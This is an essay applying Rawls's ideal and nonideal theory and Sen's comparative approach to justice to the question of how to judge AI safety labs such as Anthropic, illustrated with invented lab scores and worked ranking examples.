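# Ideal and nonideal theory as a way of judging AI safety labs

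## What it means to judge a lab against an ideal

Ideal theory and nonideal theory are two ways of working out what institutions and people ought to do. Ideal theory assumes that everyone does what the right principles require and that circumstances allow them to. Nonideal theory deals with situations where some people do not do their part or circumstances are unfavourable. The distinction comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, and philosophers have mostly debated it in relation to justice in whole societies. It also bears on the newer and more practical question of what standard people are using when they call an AI company responsible or reckless.

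*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had long presented itself as the most responsible AI lab. But on the day its shares began trading publicly in November 2026, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters. One of them was Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who had resigned, warning that the company was reckless to keep developing advanced AI. The article also quotes Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at Anthropic's rival OpenAI, who said that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed."

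Anthropic could be both the "most responsible" lab and the one "most likely to get everyone killed." Both phrases rank it against other labs, but the first is about how much care a company takes, while the second is about the probability of a catastrophe, which also depends on how powerful the company's systems are. A careful lab with the strongest models could therefore be more dangerous than a careless lab with weak ones. Coxon's complaint involves a different comparison, between Anthropic as it is and an Anthropic that stopped.

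The day before the share sale, critics led by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week in *AISN #86*, the center's newsletter. The signatories judge Anthropic by several measures in three sentences. They compare its conduct with its own warnings, saying that it races to be the first to build recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds more powerful AI) while cautioning that such AI could escape human control. They also compare the company with its own past, when its safety pledges were stronger. They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company", which implies a threshold that Anthropic fails to reach, but they do not say where that threshold lies or whether any other frontier company would meet it.

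### Why safety-focused labs exist

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. A safety-focused lab is a frontier developer that justifies its existence by saying it makes the arrival of powerful AI safer. Anthropic is the standard example. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. Several former employees told the press that the founders did so mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. On its website, Anthropic (2026) describes itself as a public benefit corporation, a company that combines profit with a stated public purpose. Its stated purpose is to secure the benefits of AI and mitigate its risks.

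In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character and conduct it wants from its models, Anthropic calls its position in the industry "peculiar" because it thinks AI might be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, yet develops it anyway. The opening chapter, *Claude's Constitution Overview*, describes this as "a calculated bet". Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, adds that a company that shows how to build the technology responsibly can raise standards across the industry, which he calls the "race to the top". In a message reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he argues that this works far better when the company is itself at the frontier.

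The argument is nonideal because its opening "if" clause assumes that other developers will keep building and that some of them will be careless. If they all stopped, or all became careful, there would be no reason to make the bet. The premise also deserves some suspicion because it partly depends on what the lab does. Powerful AI may be coming whatever any one company decides, but another strong competitor at the frontier could make it come sooner.

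### Rawls's definitions

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, divides the theory of justice into an ideal and a nonideal part. In the ideal part, he works out what a perfectly just society would be like under two assumptions. The first is strict compliance, meaning that everyone acts justly and does their share in upholding just institutions. The second is favourable circumstances, which Valentini (2012), in *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory*, describes as a society developed enough, economically and socially, to achieve justice. In the nonideal part, which comes afterwards, Rawls asks which principles to adopt under less happy conditions.

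Rawls distinguishes unfavorable conditions that come from nature or history, for which nobody is to blame, from those that come from injustice. As an example of the second kind, he imagines rival religious sects collecting weapons for a civil war. The government bans possession, and a court may convict anyone who has weapons in the house, even someone who did not know about them, unless that person can show that somebody else put them there. This law would ordinarily be unacceptable, but Rawls thinks citizens might accept it here as the lesser evil, because the armed sects threaten their freedom more than the law does.

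Labs face both sorts of trouble, although Rawls did not have labs in mind. Methods for checking what a new model will do are immature, and would be even if every company behaved perfectly. A rival that skips the checks to release its model sooner is a case of noncompliance. A lab that falls short may point to the first problem and say that nobody knows how to do better, or point to the second and say that it would lose its position if it did better.

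Rawls calls nonideal problems the "pressing and urgent" ones, but he starts with the ideal because he believes nothing else gives a systematic grasp of them. He then measures existing institutions against the ideal and counts them as unjust to the extent that they depart from it without sufficient reason. He admits that this idea is rough and that estimating the size of a departure is largely a matter of intuition.

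### Three contrasts that share a name

Since Rawls, philosophers have used "ideal" and "nonideal" for more than his two assumptions. Valentini's article surveys the resulting debate. She finds three separate contrasts in it and thinks people who conflate them often argue at cross purposes.

The contrast between full and partial compliance is the closest to Rawls's own. When everyone cooperates, each person's duty is to do a fair share of the work. When others default, it is much less clear what the remaining people owe, and Valentini offers cases that suggest different answers. Sandra, who is rich, gives her fair share to relieve poverty while nobody else gives anything. She could help many more people at little cost to herself, so many would think she ought to give more. Hugh campaigns for reform five hours a week. The campaign needs more people, and extra hours from Hugh would hardly speed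 it up, so his fair share may be enough. Jason could protest against the unjust imprisonment of an activist, but no one will join him, and protesting alone would change nothing and make him enemies, so perhaps he need not do even his share. Valentini doubts that any single principle covers all these cases. She tentatively suggests that people should do what is reasonably within their power, and that what is reasonable depends on the situation. A lab whose competitors neglect safety could resemble Sandra, Hugh or Jason, depending on how much good its extra effort would do.

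Utopian and realistic theories differ over which facts a standard should take into account. The philosopher G. A. Cohen held that principles of justice do not depend on facts. Rawls assumes moderate scarcity and limited altruism. Political realists want theorists to allow for greed, corruptibility and existing power as well. Valentini uses invented figures to show why the choice matters. Suppose full justice required the wealthy to give 60% of their income to the poor, but most of them would resist. A principle based on the assumption that they are selfish might require only 1%. They might pay it, but judging them by that lower figure would hide how badly they were behaving.

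Her answer, taken from the political theorist Joseph Carens, is that how realistic a standard should be depends on what it is for. A standard for measuring how far a society is failing should not assume that people will act unjustly, while advice that has to work here and now should allow for it. The same applies to labs. Someone who wants to know how far the AI industry falls short of good conduct should not build commercial pressure into the standard, since that pressure is part of what has gone wrong. Someone advising a single lab on whether to delay a release next month has to take the pressure into account.

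The remaining contrast, between end-state and transitional theory, separates a long-term goal from the steps towards it. A description of how the world should eventually manage advanced AI would be end-state theory, while an argument about which safety law to pass this year would be transitional. One could accept either without having worked out the other. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen disagreed with Rawls about whether the goal has to come first, and made his case in his own terms. As Stemplowska (2014) explains in *Sen's Modest Justice*, a transcendental theory concentrates on identifying perfect justice, while a comparative approach ranks the readily available options for reform.

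"Transcendental" and "ideal" overlap in meaning but are not synonyms. Kulicki (2010), in *Transcendental and Comparative Theories of Justice*, treats them as equivalent for his purposes and notes that Sen does not discuss the ideal/nonideal distinction in *The Idea of Justice*. Stemplowska distinguishes them with the example of a theorist who looks for the best possible arrangement for very selfish, manipulative and undisciplined creatures. This search would be transcendental because it aims at an optimum, but it would not assume anything close to full compliance. The same is true of a search for the best possible lab in an industry full of careless ones.

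### Perfect, better, good enough

A person who passes judgement on a lab may be giving any of three kinds of verdict, and each needs different materials.

Judging whether a lab is perfect requires a full account of what it ought to do. For example, the claim "This lab does everything that a developer in its position should do" is false if the lab fails to do even one of those things. Judging whether a lab is better or worse requires something to compare it with and a criterion for the comparison, as in "This lab tests its models more thoroughly before release than its nearest rival does." The lab can be compared with a rival, with itself three years ago, or with the situation if it had never existed. Judging whether a lab is good enough requires a minimum standard but no comparison with a rival, as in "This lab's security is strong enough to keep thieves from stealing its models."

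A lab can do better than its rivals and still not be good enough. Mowshowitz, who follows the industry closely and both praises and criticises Anthropic, writes that a lab can be "best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment." Conversely, if every company took great care, the lab in last place might still be good enough.

An example from Rawls shows how little a favourable comparison may establish. He imagines city-states that have always killed their prisoners of war and now agree to enslave them instead. He thinks the new practice might be less unjust and defensible as an advance on the old one, but he does not think it just. He expects prisoner exchanges to replace it eventually.

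Mowshowitz thinks a verdict on Anthropic depends partly on how hard it turns out to be to make AI safe. If the company's methods can solve the problem, careful work might be enough. If the problem is far too hard for them, he writes, things look grim for everyone. In that case even a lab that did everything a lab could do would fail, and the standard would really be a test of whether anyone should be building these systems yet.

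Much of the dispute over Anthropic looks different once comparing it with other labs is separated from judging whether it is good enough. Its supporters can hold that it is the most responsible lab, and the signatories of the statement can hold that it is not a safe company, without contradicting each other. A lab can be better than its rivals and still not be good enough. Its flaws also do not show that the world would be better off without it.

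### Which perfect lab?

Even calling a lab perfect is ambiguous, because Rawls limited his theory to what he calls the basic structure of society: the political constitution and the main economic and social arrangements, such as competitive markets and the legal protection of freedom of thought. He warns that his principles may not work for private associations, though he hopes that a suitably modified theory would help with other cases. A lab is a single agent inside a society, so his principles about basic liberties and the distribution of advantages don't provide a ready-made test for it, and a responsible company is in any case different from a just society.

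The way the question is put does carry over to a lab, with one complication. The assumption that everyone complies covers all of a society, but for a lab it splits in two, because the lab may do what it should while the companies and governments around it do not. One can therefore idealise the lab, its surroundings, or both. *The Value of Ideal Theory*, a chapter on Rawls, draws a related distinction between ideal-method theory, which relies on simplifying assumptions that do not match the actual world, and ideal-content theory, which supplies the criteria for a perfectly just institution.

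| | In the actual world | In an ideal world |
|---|---|---|
| The actual lab | What the company does now, among its present rivals and under present law | What the same company would do if its rivals were careful and regulation worked |
| An ideal lab | The best conduct open to a developer when some rivals cut corners | The best conduct for a developer when everyone else also acts well |

An ideal lab in an ideal world might not build frontier models. If every company and government could rely on the others to wait until the science was ready, nobody would need a careful developer at the frontier, and the best developer might stick to safety research and modest systems. In the actual world, a lab with the same values and competence might build frontier models, if the argument for safety-focused labs is sound. The claim that a perfect lab would not build them can therefore be true of the ideal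 world and false of the actual one.

Critics of Anthropic need not be confusing the ideal world with the actual one, however. Many of them think the best lab would refuse to build even here, with rivals as they are. Their dispute with Anthropic then falls entirely in the bottom left of the table. It is about whether a careful competitor makes the race safer or merely faster, and a better description of the ideal world would not settle it. The top right concerns what a company would do if its rivals were careful. If it would keep racing, it cannot blame its rivals for the race. Outsiders can only guess whether it would, since nobody has seen it in that situation.

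The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick discussed the bottom right of the table long before Rawls. Some moral theorists of his time thought ethics was the study of the rules of behaviour in a society of perfect people. In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick called such a study "doubly ideal", because it concerns what people ought to do in a society that does not exist but ought to. He thought it was at best a preliminary to what people usually want to know, which is their duty in present conditions. He argued that even if we knew the exact rules of a happier future society, it would still be doubtful how far anyone should imitate them now.

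Sidgwick also worried that ideals can point in opposite directions. One ideal society might end the division between rich and poor by making the rich far more generous, and it would contain much more almsgiving than the present one. Another might end it through arrangements that let the poor secure more for themselves, and it would contain none. Ideals for AI development can differ in the same way. In one ideal world, every developer has become a safety-focused lab. In another, there are no such labs, because countries build the most powerful systems jointly or have agreed not to build them. Someone with the first world in mind will see Anthropic as an early and imperfect version of what its rivals should become, while someone with the second in mind will see a company that, however well it behaves, should eventually have no reason to exist.

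## Sen's case that rankings need no perfect example

Two people can disagree about how the world should eventually develop AI and still agree that one existing lab behaves better than another. In *The Idea of Justice*, Sen (2009) argues that people can rank imperfect options without first agreeing on a perfect one, and that knowing the perfect one would not give them the ranking. He writes about justice in societies and does not discuss AI companies, so applying his argument to labs extends it.

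The book followed a 2006 article, *What Do We Want from a Theory of Justice?*, in which Sen makes two objections to theories that start from a perfectly just society, as Rawls's does. The first, about feasibility, is that people who reason carefully and impartially may never agree on what a perfectly just society is. The second, about redundancy, is that even if they did agree, the description would be neither necessary nor sufficient for choosing between the options they actually have, because they could rank two imperfect societies without it and couldn't work out the ranking from it alone.

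### Three children and a flute

To show why agreement might fail, Sen imagines three children quarrelling over a flute. Only Anne can play it, Bob is so poor that he has no toys of his own, and Carla spent months making the flute. None of them disputes these facts. An adult who heard only one child would probably give that child the flute, but one who heard all three would have a hard decision.

An economic egalitarian would favour Bob. A libertarian, who believes people have a right to what they make, would favour Carla. A utilitarian, who cares about total happiness, might lean towards Anne because she would enjoy the flute most, but would also have to consider how little else Bob has and whether people will keep making things if others take them away. The children agree that it is good to have the flute but disagree about the principle for sharing things out, and an impartial person could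 defend any of the three arguments.

This is a problem for Rawls because his theory relies on unanimity. He imagines people choosing principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will be in it, and expects them all to choose the same ones. The veil prevents them from favouring themselves, but they could still disagree as the egalitarian and the libertarian do about the flute. Roger's review of the book, *Amartya Sen and the Idea of Justice*, notes that people behind the veil could have good reasons to choose the economist John Harsanyi's utilitarian principle over Rawls's principle of doing the best for the worst-off. Rawls conceded in later work that his is only one of many reasonable conceptions of justice. Sen thinks this concession means the original theory cannot get past its first stage, the choice of principles, since different principles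 would call for different institutions.

Ideas of the perfect lab can conflict in the same way. One person might want the lab to publish its models in full so that independent scientists can look for faults, while another might want it to keep them private so that criminals cannot use them. Both have impartial reasons and might never agree, so requiring them to agree first could prevent anyone from comparing real labs.

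The flute story has a weakness, though. An adult who must decide who gets the flute, and who compares the three possible outcomes without imagining a perfect society, still faces the same three principles. So disagreement can block a comparison as well as the choice of an ideal. Sen accepts this but argues that it blocks only some comparisons, while a theory that has to begin with an agreed ideal cannot begin without one.

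### Comparing two mountains without Everest

The simpler half of the redundancy objection is the claim that an ideal is unnecessary. In *The Idea of Justice*, Sen points out that knowing Mount Everest is the tallest mountain in the world does not help anyone compare Kilimanjaro with Mount McKinley. McKinley, at about 6,190 metres, is taller than Kilimanjaro, at about 5,895, and would be even if nobody had ever discovered Everest. Comparing two things, he writes, is generally "a matter between them". Similarly, someone can argue that a Van Gogh is better than a Picasso without naming the best picture in the world.

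Sen thinks societies, too, can be ranked without a perfect example. In his lecture *The Idea of Justice*, which shares its title with his later book, Sen (2008) compares the United States of the time, where more than 40 million people had no medical insurance, with an imaginary United States that had solved this problem but none of its others. Neither country is perfectly just, so a theory that only sorted societies into "just" and "not just" would class both as "not just", although the imaginary one is clearly better.

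Sen's main historical example is slavery. Adam Smith, the Marquis de Condorcet and Mary Wollstonecraft all argued for abolition in the eighteenth century. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) supposes that Smith would have wanted a larger role for markets after abolition than Wollstonecraft would have thought ideal. They could still agree that slavery had to end, without believing that ending it would make the world perfectly just.

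Gledhill, in *In Defense of Transcendental Institutionalism*, doubts that the opponents of slavery relied on comparison alone. In his view, comparisons presuppose a common standard, and the argument against slavery was an argument for applying that standard to more people. He thinks ideal theory makes the standard explicit, which helps people see whether it applies more widely than they had recognised. This is a reasonable reply to the example, but it does not show that a complete ideal is needed. One can hold that enslaved people count as much as anyone else without knowing how a perfect society would organise its markets, and Gledhill grants that abolition did not require a consensus on a theory of the perfect society.

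The mountain analogy also makes comparison look easier than it usually is, because height is a single quantity that everyone measures in the same way. The analogy shows that people can compare two things without knowing the maximum, but they still need something to measure. Valentini has replied to Sen that theories like Rawls's supply it. The philosopher A. John Simmons defends ideal theory on different grounds, which Gledhill summarises as the need for an integrated end to pursue.

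Sen's narrow point is enough to justify much ordinary criticism of labs. Suppose one lab keeps its models on well-guarded computers and another lets every contractor download them. An inspector can say that the first lab has better security without knowing what perfect security would involve.

### What the Mona Lisa leaves open

In *The Idea of Justice*, Sen argues that identifying the ideal is not enough, in general, to rank the alternatives. Suppose a woman thinks the *Mona Lisa* is the best picture in the world. We can't tell from this whether she prefers a Picasso to a Van Gogh. If she were ranking the *Mona Lisa* and three other paintings, she could put the other three in any of six orders and still hold that opinion.

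A natural way to rank the others is by how close they come to the best, and this works for mountains. Everest is about 8,849 metres high. McKinley is 2,659 metres lower and Kilimanjaro 2,954 metres lower, so McKinley ranks higher. But anyone who can do this subtraction already knows the heights of both mountains and could compare them directly.

Sen gives three reasons why "distance" from perfect justice is not a ready-made measure for comparing societies. Societies can depart from the ideal in different areas, they can do so in several ways within one area, and there are different methods of weighing one departure against another. Rawls's own principles illustrate the difficulty. They require equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and they allow economic inequalities only if these benefit the worst-off as much as possible (the difference principle). One country might censor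 newspapers but look after its poor, while another has a free press but neglects its poor. A perfectly just country would have a free press and look after its poor, but knowing this is not enough to determine which of the two is further from perfection.

Some theories of ideal justice contain part of a ranking. *The Idea of Justice* acknowledges that Rawls's difference principle gives a reason to rank economic arrangements by how well the worst-off do under them. Rawls says much less about how to compare violations of different liberties. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick wants every libertarian right fulfilled and dismisses the question of trading off one kind of violation against another. Sen does not regard this as a flaw in Nozick's ideal, which answers a different question, but the ideal does not help someone choose between two governments that both violate rights. A list of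 absolute duties for AI companies would have the same limitation if every company broke at least one of them.

Closeness to an ideal can also mislead when the ideal is clear. Sen describes a person who likes red wine best, white wine less, and a mixture of the two least of all. The mixture contains some red, so in that sense it is closer to the ideal than white wine is, but the person likes it less. Similarly, suppose the ideal is for a lab to publish all its test results. A lab that publishes only the reassuring half is closer to that ideal than one that publishes none, but it may leave the public with a more mistaken idea of how safe its models are.

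Sen allows that a theory could both identify the ideal and rank everything below it, and he calls this a "conglomerate" theory. He claims that the ranking would then come from the additional material in the theory, not from the ideal.

Philosophers can also reject part of Sen's argument and still accept his advice. *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, separates the claim that ideal theories are redundant from the claim that philosophers should spend less time on them and more on changes that would make the world more just. It rejects the first claim but defends the second using Sen's separate criticism of how political philosophers currently work. The case for putting practical comparisons first therefore does not depend entirely on his analogies with mountains and paintings.

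### Rankings with gaps

Sen thinks that people who reason about justice should expect to end up with a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked. In *The Idea of Justice*, he observes that we can be sure continuing famines in a prosperous world are unjust without being able to say exactly how much tax a country should put on petrol. Not knowing the right petrol tax is no reason to doubt the judgement about famine.

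Sen calls a gap in a ranking tentative when it exists because people have not finished thinking or lack information, since more work might close it. He calls a gap assertive when someone has considered everything relevant and concludes that neither option is at least as good as the other. Outsiders may be unable to say which of two AI labs has better security because neither has let anyone inspect it, and an inspection would close that gap. Even if they knew everything about both labs, they might still be unable to say whether one lab's better security makes up for its worse testing.

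Sen illustrates the assertive kind with a man called Ashraf, who is trying to stop a terrorist group. The group has threatened to destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and to kill a thousand people somewhere else. Ashraf can prevent only one of these. Sen thinks Ashraf could reason as well as anyone can and still be unable to rank them. The argument only needs some pair that careful reasoning does not settle, so it can hold even though many readers will feel sure that the thousand lives matter more. Sen adds that the lack of a common unit does not cause the difficulty. If he loved bananas and hated apples, he would choose a banana without hesitation, although no unit measures both.

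Ashraf still has to act, and here Sen relies on a distinction between best and maximal options. An option is best, or optimal, if it is at least as good as every other option. It is maximal if no other option is better. When the ranking has gaps, an option can be maximal without being best. Suppose *x* and *y* are both better than *z*, but neither *x* nor *y* is at least as good as the other. Then none of the three is best. Both *x* and *y* are maximal, because no option is better than either of them, but *z* is not.

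A finite list always has at least one maximal option, meaning one that no other option beats, if the ranking is transitive. In a transitive ranking, if one option is better than a second and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. A search for a maximal option can start anywhere on the list and move to a better option whenever there is one. Transitivity prevents the search from returning to an earlier option, so on a finite list it must eventually reach one that no other option beats.

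Sen thinks it is reasonable to choose any maximal option, and that holding out for the best option can be foolish. His example is Buridan's ass, the donkey of legend that starved between two haystacks because it could not work out which was better. Either haystack was better than starving, and the donkey knew enough to see that.

Gaps also arise when people disagree. If each person has a complete ranking but the rankings differ, *The Idea of Justice* suggests looking at their intersection, the set of comparisons on which everyone agrees. This is safer than majority voting on each pair. Condorcet showed that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which leaves no option unbeaten. Unanimous comparisons cannot form such a cycle if each person's ranking is transitive. But one eccentric person can remove a comparison that everyone else accepts. Sen answers that a ranking should count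 only if a person can reasonably defend it after listening to others, but someone then has to judge which defences are reasonable.

People can reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Sen mentions the politician Edmund Burke, who impeached Warren Hastings of the British East India Company on several grounds without saying which mattered most. Sen also lists four objections to the 2003 invasion of Iraq: it lacked international agreement, it was based on poor information about Iraq's weapons, officials misled the public about the case for it, and it had bad consequences. He argues that if all the serious considerations lead to the same conclusion, nobody has to decide how much each one matters.

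The statement against Anthropic also has more than one ground. Its signatories object both to the company's racing and to its weaker safety pledges, and they do not have to agree on which is worse. But Sen's method requires all the considerations that survive scrutiny to support the same ranking, and any that favour the company must be included. A defender who thinks Anthropic's safety research counts in its favour would say the grounds conflict, and the two sides would then have to weigh them.

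### Three invented labs

A small example with invented labs and scores shows how much a partial ordering can settle. Security means how well a lab protects its models from theft, testing means how thoroughly it checks them before release, and candour means how openly it reports what goes wrong.

| Invented scores out of 10 | Security | Testing | Candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Lab B | 5 | 5 | 4 |
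| Lab C | 4 | 9 | 5 |

Lab A beats Lab B on every criterion, so it ranks higher however much weight anyone gives to security, testing or candour. The scores need only show which lab does better on each criterion, not by how much.

B is one point ahead of C on security, but C is four points ahead on testing and one point ahead on candour. Suppose the people judging the labs disagree about the weights, which add up to 1, but agree that each criterion should get at least 0.2. The weights that help B most are then 0.6 for security and 0.2 for each of the others. With these weights, C gains 0.8 from testing and 0.2 from candour and loses 0.6 from security, so it is still ahead by 0.4. Since these are the worst weights for C, it also wins with any others that meet the same conditions.

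C's win over B depends on the lower limit of 0.2. A judge who gave security a weight of 0.8, testing 0.05 and candour 0.15 would put B ahead of C, by 4.85 to 4.40. The judges also have to believe that a four-point lead in testing is large, which depends on how they drew up the scale. C's win over B is therefore less robust than A's, though it still does not rely on an ideal.

A and C have the same score for candour. A is three points ahead on security and C is three points ahead on testing, so A wins if security has more weight than testing and C wins if it has less. One judge might choose weights of 0.5 for security, 0.3 for testing and 0.2 for candour, which gives A 6.3, C 5.7 and B 4.8. Another might choose 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, which gives C 6.8, A 5.9 and B 4.7. Both judges put B last, but they disagree about whether A or C is first.

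A and C are therefore unranked in the ordering that the judges share. This differs from a tie, in which any small improvement in A would put it ahead. If A raises its candour from 5 to 6, the second judge gives it 6.2, which is still below C's 6.8, so the judges still disagree. In Sen's terms, A and C are both maximal and neither is best. An official choosing one of the three labs as a supplier could reasonably pick A or C, and would have a good reason not to pick B, without anyone having described a perfect lab.

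### Adding a perfect lab to the example

Suppose the judges do agree on an ideal, a lab that scores 10 on everything. Lab A falls short of it by 3 points on security, 4 on testing and 5 on candour. Lab C falls short by 6, 1 and 5. To say which lab is closer to the ideal, the judges have to choose among several ways of combining these numbers.

| Invented example: closeness to a lab scoring 10 on everything | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
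|---|---|---|---|
| Total shortfall in points | 12 | 16 | 12 |
| Straight-line distance | 7.07 | 9.27 | 7.87 |
| Largest single shortfall | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Criteria within one point of the ideal | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Adding up the shortfalls gives a tie between A and C. This method isn't neutral, because it gives all three criteria equal weight. Each lab's total shortfall is 30 minus its total score, so the judges could have reached the same result by adding up the original scores, without mentioning the ideal.

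Straight-line distance, the ordinary distance between two points in space, is the square root of the sum of the squared shortfalls. It is 7.07 for A (the square root of 50) and 7.87 for C (the square root of 62), so A is closer. Squaring makes a large shortfall count for much more than several small ones, and C's poor security alone accounts for 36 of its 62. A judge who thinks serious weaknesses are especially dangerous might accept this. One who goes further and thinks a lab is only as safe as its weakest point would compare the labs by their largest single shortfall, which also puts A first but leaves C level with B.

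If the judges count the criteria on which each lab comes within one point of perfection, C ranks first because of its 9 for testing. A and B tie, although A is better on every criterion and was obviously the better lab of the two before the judges introduced the ideal.

All four methods use the same ideal and the same scores, but they give different answers about A and C because each weighs failings against one another differently. The perfect scores don't show which weighting is right. The judges might have good reasons for choosing one method. If thieves could do enormous damage with a stolen model, for example, the judges would have reason to treat a large gap in security as worse than several small gaps elsewhere. But this reason is about what happens when security fails, and the judges could have used it to give security more weight when they first compared A with C.

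### Comparisons that hold and comparisons that fail

Sen's argument therefore supports some rankings of labs without an ideal. One lab ranks above another if it is at least as good on every criterion that matters and better on at least one. It also ranks higher if its advantages outweigh its disadvantages under every set of weights that the judges consider reasonable. If two labs have different strengths and reasonable people weigh them differently, the two may have no ranking.

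The number of comparisons that succeed depends heavily on the list of criteria. Suppose Lab B's models are much weaker than A's and C's, and the judges add a fourth criterion for how little harm a lab's models could do if control of them failed. B scores 9 on it, while A and C score 3. With equal weights, B now averages 5.75 and the others 5.25, so B moves from last to first. If the new criterion has only a tenth of the weight and the other three share the rest equally, B is last again, with 5.1 against 5.7.

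The disagreement over whether Anthropic is the most responsible lab or the most dangerous one has a similar form. Both sides might accept that a perfect lab would be careful and would build nothing that could cause a catastrophe. They would still disagree about Anthropic, because they differ on how far a lab's care can make up for the danger of more powerful models.

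## What a comparison takes from a theory of good conduct

Anyone who ranks labs needs criteria and, if the labs have different strengths, some idea of which criteria matter more. In the example of the three invented labs, the judges already had criteria and a range of acceptable weights. Several philosophers have replied to Sen that criteria and weights come from the kind of theory he calls redundant. Like Sen, they write about societies, so applying their replies to labs is again an extension.

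### Easy pairs and hard pairs

Valentini's 2011 reply to Sen, *A Paradigm Shift in Theorizing about Justice?*, agrees with him that some comparisons need no account of perfect justice. If two societies are alike except that one arrests people arbitrarily, that one is obviously less just. But she thinks the example shows more than that, because such judgements need no theory at all. People make them first and use them to test theories. If a theory permitted the torture of children, that would be enough to reject it.

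Valentini thinks people need a theory for cases where their intuitions are shaky or conflict. Is a society that arbitrarily arrests some of its citizens more unjust than one that leaves some of them destitute? Is a country with the death penalty less just than one that has abolished it but has far more serious crime? To answer, people have to decide what matters more and check whether their separate convictions are consistent. She argues that this work gradually produces a general picture of what justice requires, and that nobody could give coherent guidance without one.

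Pairs of labs can also be easy or hard to compare. Suppose two labs are alike except that one publishes the results of its safety tests and the other does not. Most people would rank the first one higher without consulting a theory of corporate conduct. This judgement depends on the labs being otherwise alike. If the published results included instructions for making a dangerous virus, the comparison would no longer be easy. Now suppose one lab has stronger security and the other is more candid about its faults. Many people would hesitate to rank these two, and those who did rank them might disagree.

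Sen has a good answer on the easy pairs, which is that an easy comparison can still be important. Abolitionists could oppose slavery without knowing whether it was worse than famine. Boot (2011), in *The Aim of a Theory of Justice*, rejects Sen's main thesis but accepts that lacking an agreed theory is no excuse for tolerating flagrant injustice. Similarly, nobody should have to finish a theory of good labs before objecting to a lab that hides a dangerous fault.

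Sen relies on public reasoning for the hard pairs. In *Unlocatable Justice* (2010), a review of his book, Bénicourt quotes him rejecting the search for predetermined weights because further scrutiny and public discussion may reasonably change them. She objects that reasoned debate does not necessarily lead to consensus. In *On Sen on comparative justice* (2013), Kukathas also finds that Sen never develops the comparative theory he promises, but welcomes this. Kukathas argues that if values are as plural as Sen believes, justice is only one of them and should not frame all ethical and political thought.

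Boot uses a voting example to show how discussion can fail. Three parties agree that a just distribution of welfare should take account of need, utility and liberty, but they rank these principles differently. The first party ranks them need, utility, liberty; the second, liberty, need, utility; and the third, utility, liberty, need. A majority then prefers need to utility, utility to liberty, and liberty to need. Condorcet described this kind of cycle, in which majority voting cannot give any principle priority. Boot concludes that social choice, the study of how to combine individual rankings into a collective one, reflects such disagreements without resolving them. He thinks a theory of justice should supply a ranking and the reasons for it.

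But each of the three parties could write a theory defending its own order, and they would still disagree. Boot replies that whether a theory succeeds is a separate question from whether people need one. That is fair, but Sen can still reply that people have to manage with partial rankings until a theory succeeds.

### Choosing what to measure

Height is an agreed measure, but Bénicourt points out that with justice, choosing the measure is part of the problem. Two people can measure accurately and still may rank the same two societies in opposite orders, if one measures justice by liberty and the other by collective happiness.

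Boot shows that the difficulty can arise even with mountains. Mont Blanc is higher than the Matterhorn, but if the criterion is how hard a mountain is to climb, the Matterhorn may rank above Mont Blanc and K2 above Everest. He borrows the philosopher Ruth Chang's term "covering value" for the value by which people compare things. Height has a single dimension, while the artistic quality of a painting has several, such as expressiveness and originality. Boot thinks justice is more like artistic quality. If one person has fewer resources and another has less welfare, nobody can say which is worse off without deciding how much resources and welfare each matter.

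Responsibility is a covering value too. One person who calls a lab responsible may mean that it tests its models carefully, and another may mean that it refuses to build models it cannot control. They could agree on every fact about two labs and still rank them differently.

Sen can grant all this. He said that climbers can compare two mountains without knowing about Everest, but he didn't deny that they need to know what height is. Boot's example shows more clearly than Sen's that the same criterion determines which mountain ranks first in the world and which of two lesser mountains ranks higher. Changing the criterion from height to difficulty can change both answers.

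### Criteria are not a complete ideal

Boot builds his main argument on this point. As he understands it, a theory of justice identifies the relevant criteria, puts them in order and specifies where they apply. The ordered criteria determine both what a perfectly just society would be and which of two imperfect societies is more just. The theory can therefore rank imperfect societies, even though Sen is right that its description of the perfect society does not produce the ranking.

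The dispute depends on the difference between a list of criteria with priorities and a full description of a perfect institution. A person can have either without the other. The judges who agreed that an ideal lab would score 10 for security, testing and candour had described a perfect lab, but had not decided how to trade one criterion against another. Conversely, someone who has decided that security matters twice as much as candour can rank many labs without knowing what the best possible lab would be like. To find that out, they would also need to know how much security and candour a lab can achieve, and whether more of one means less of the other.

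Boot and Sen therefore disagree less than they seem to, because hard comparisons need ordered criteria, as Boot shows, but not an account of perfection, as Sen shows. Sen could classify Boot's theory as a conglomerate theory, which has both an ideal and a ranking. Boot would reply that Sen was wrong to describe Rawls's theory as if it lacked the weights, since Rawls always regarded them as an essential part of a conception of justice.

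Valentini adds that Rawls's ideal is mostly a set of ordered principles rather than a blueprint for one perfect set of institutions. Fair equality of opportunity, for example, may require affirmative action in a society with widespread racial prejudice, but the same policy would violate that principle in a society without prejudice. A theory of good labs could work the same way. A principle that outsiders should be able to check a lab's claims might require resident inspectors at a secretive lab but not at one that already gave independent scientists full access.

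### How Rawls's principles rank societies

Rawls puts his principles in lexical order, as in a dictionary, which compares the second letters of two words only if their first letters are the same. Equal basic liberties come first, then fair equality of opportunity, then the difference principle. Valentini points out that this order already settles many comparisons between imperfect societies. For example, it ranks a society that violates basic liberties as more unjust than one that respects them, however unequal incomes are in the second.

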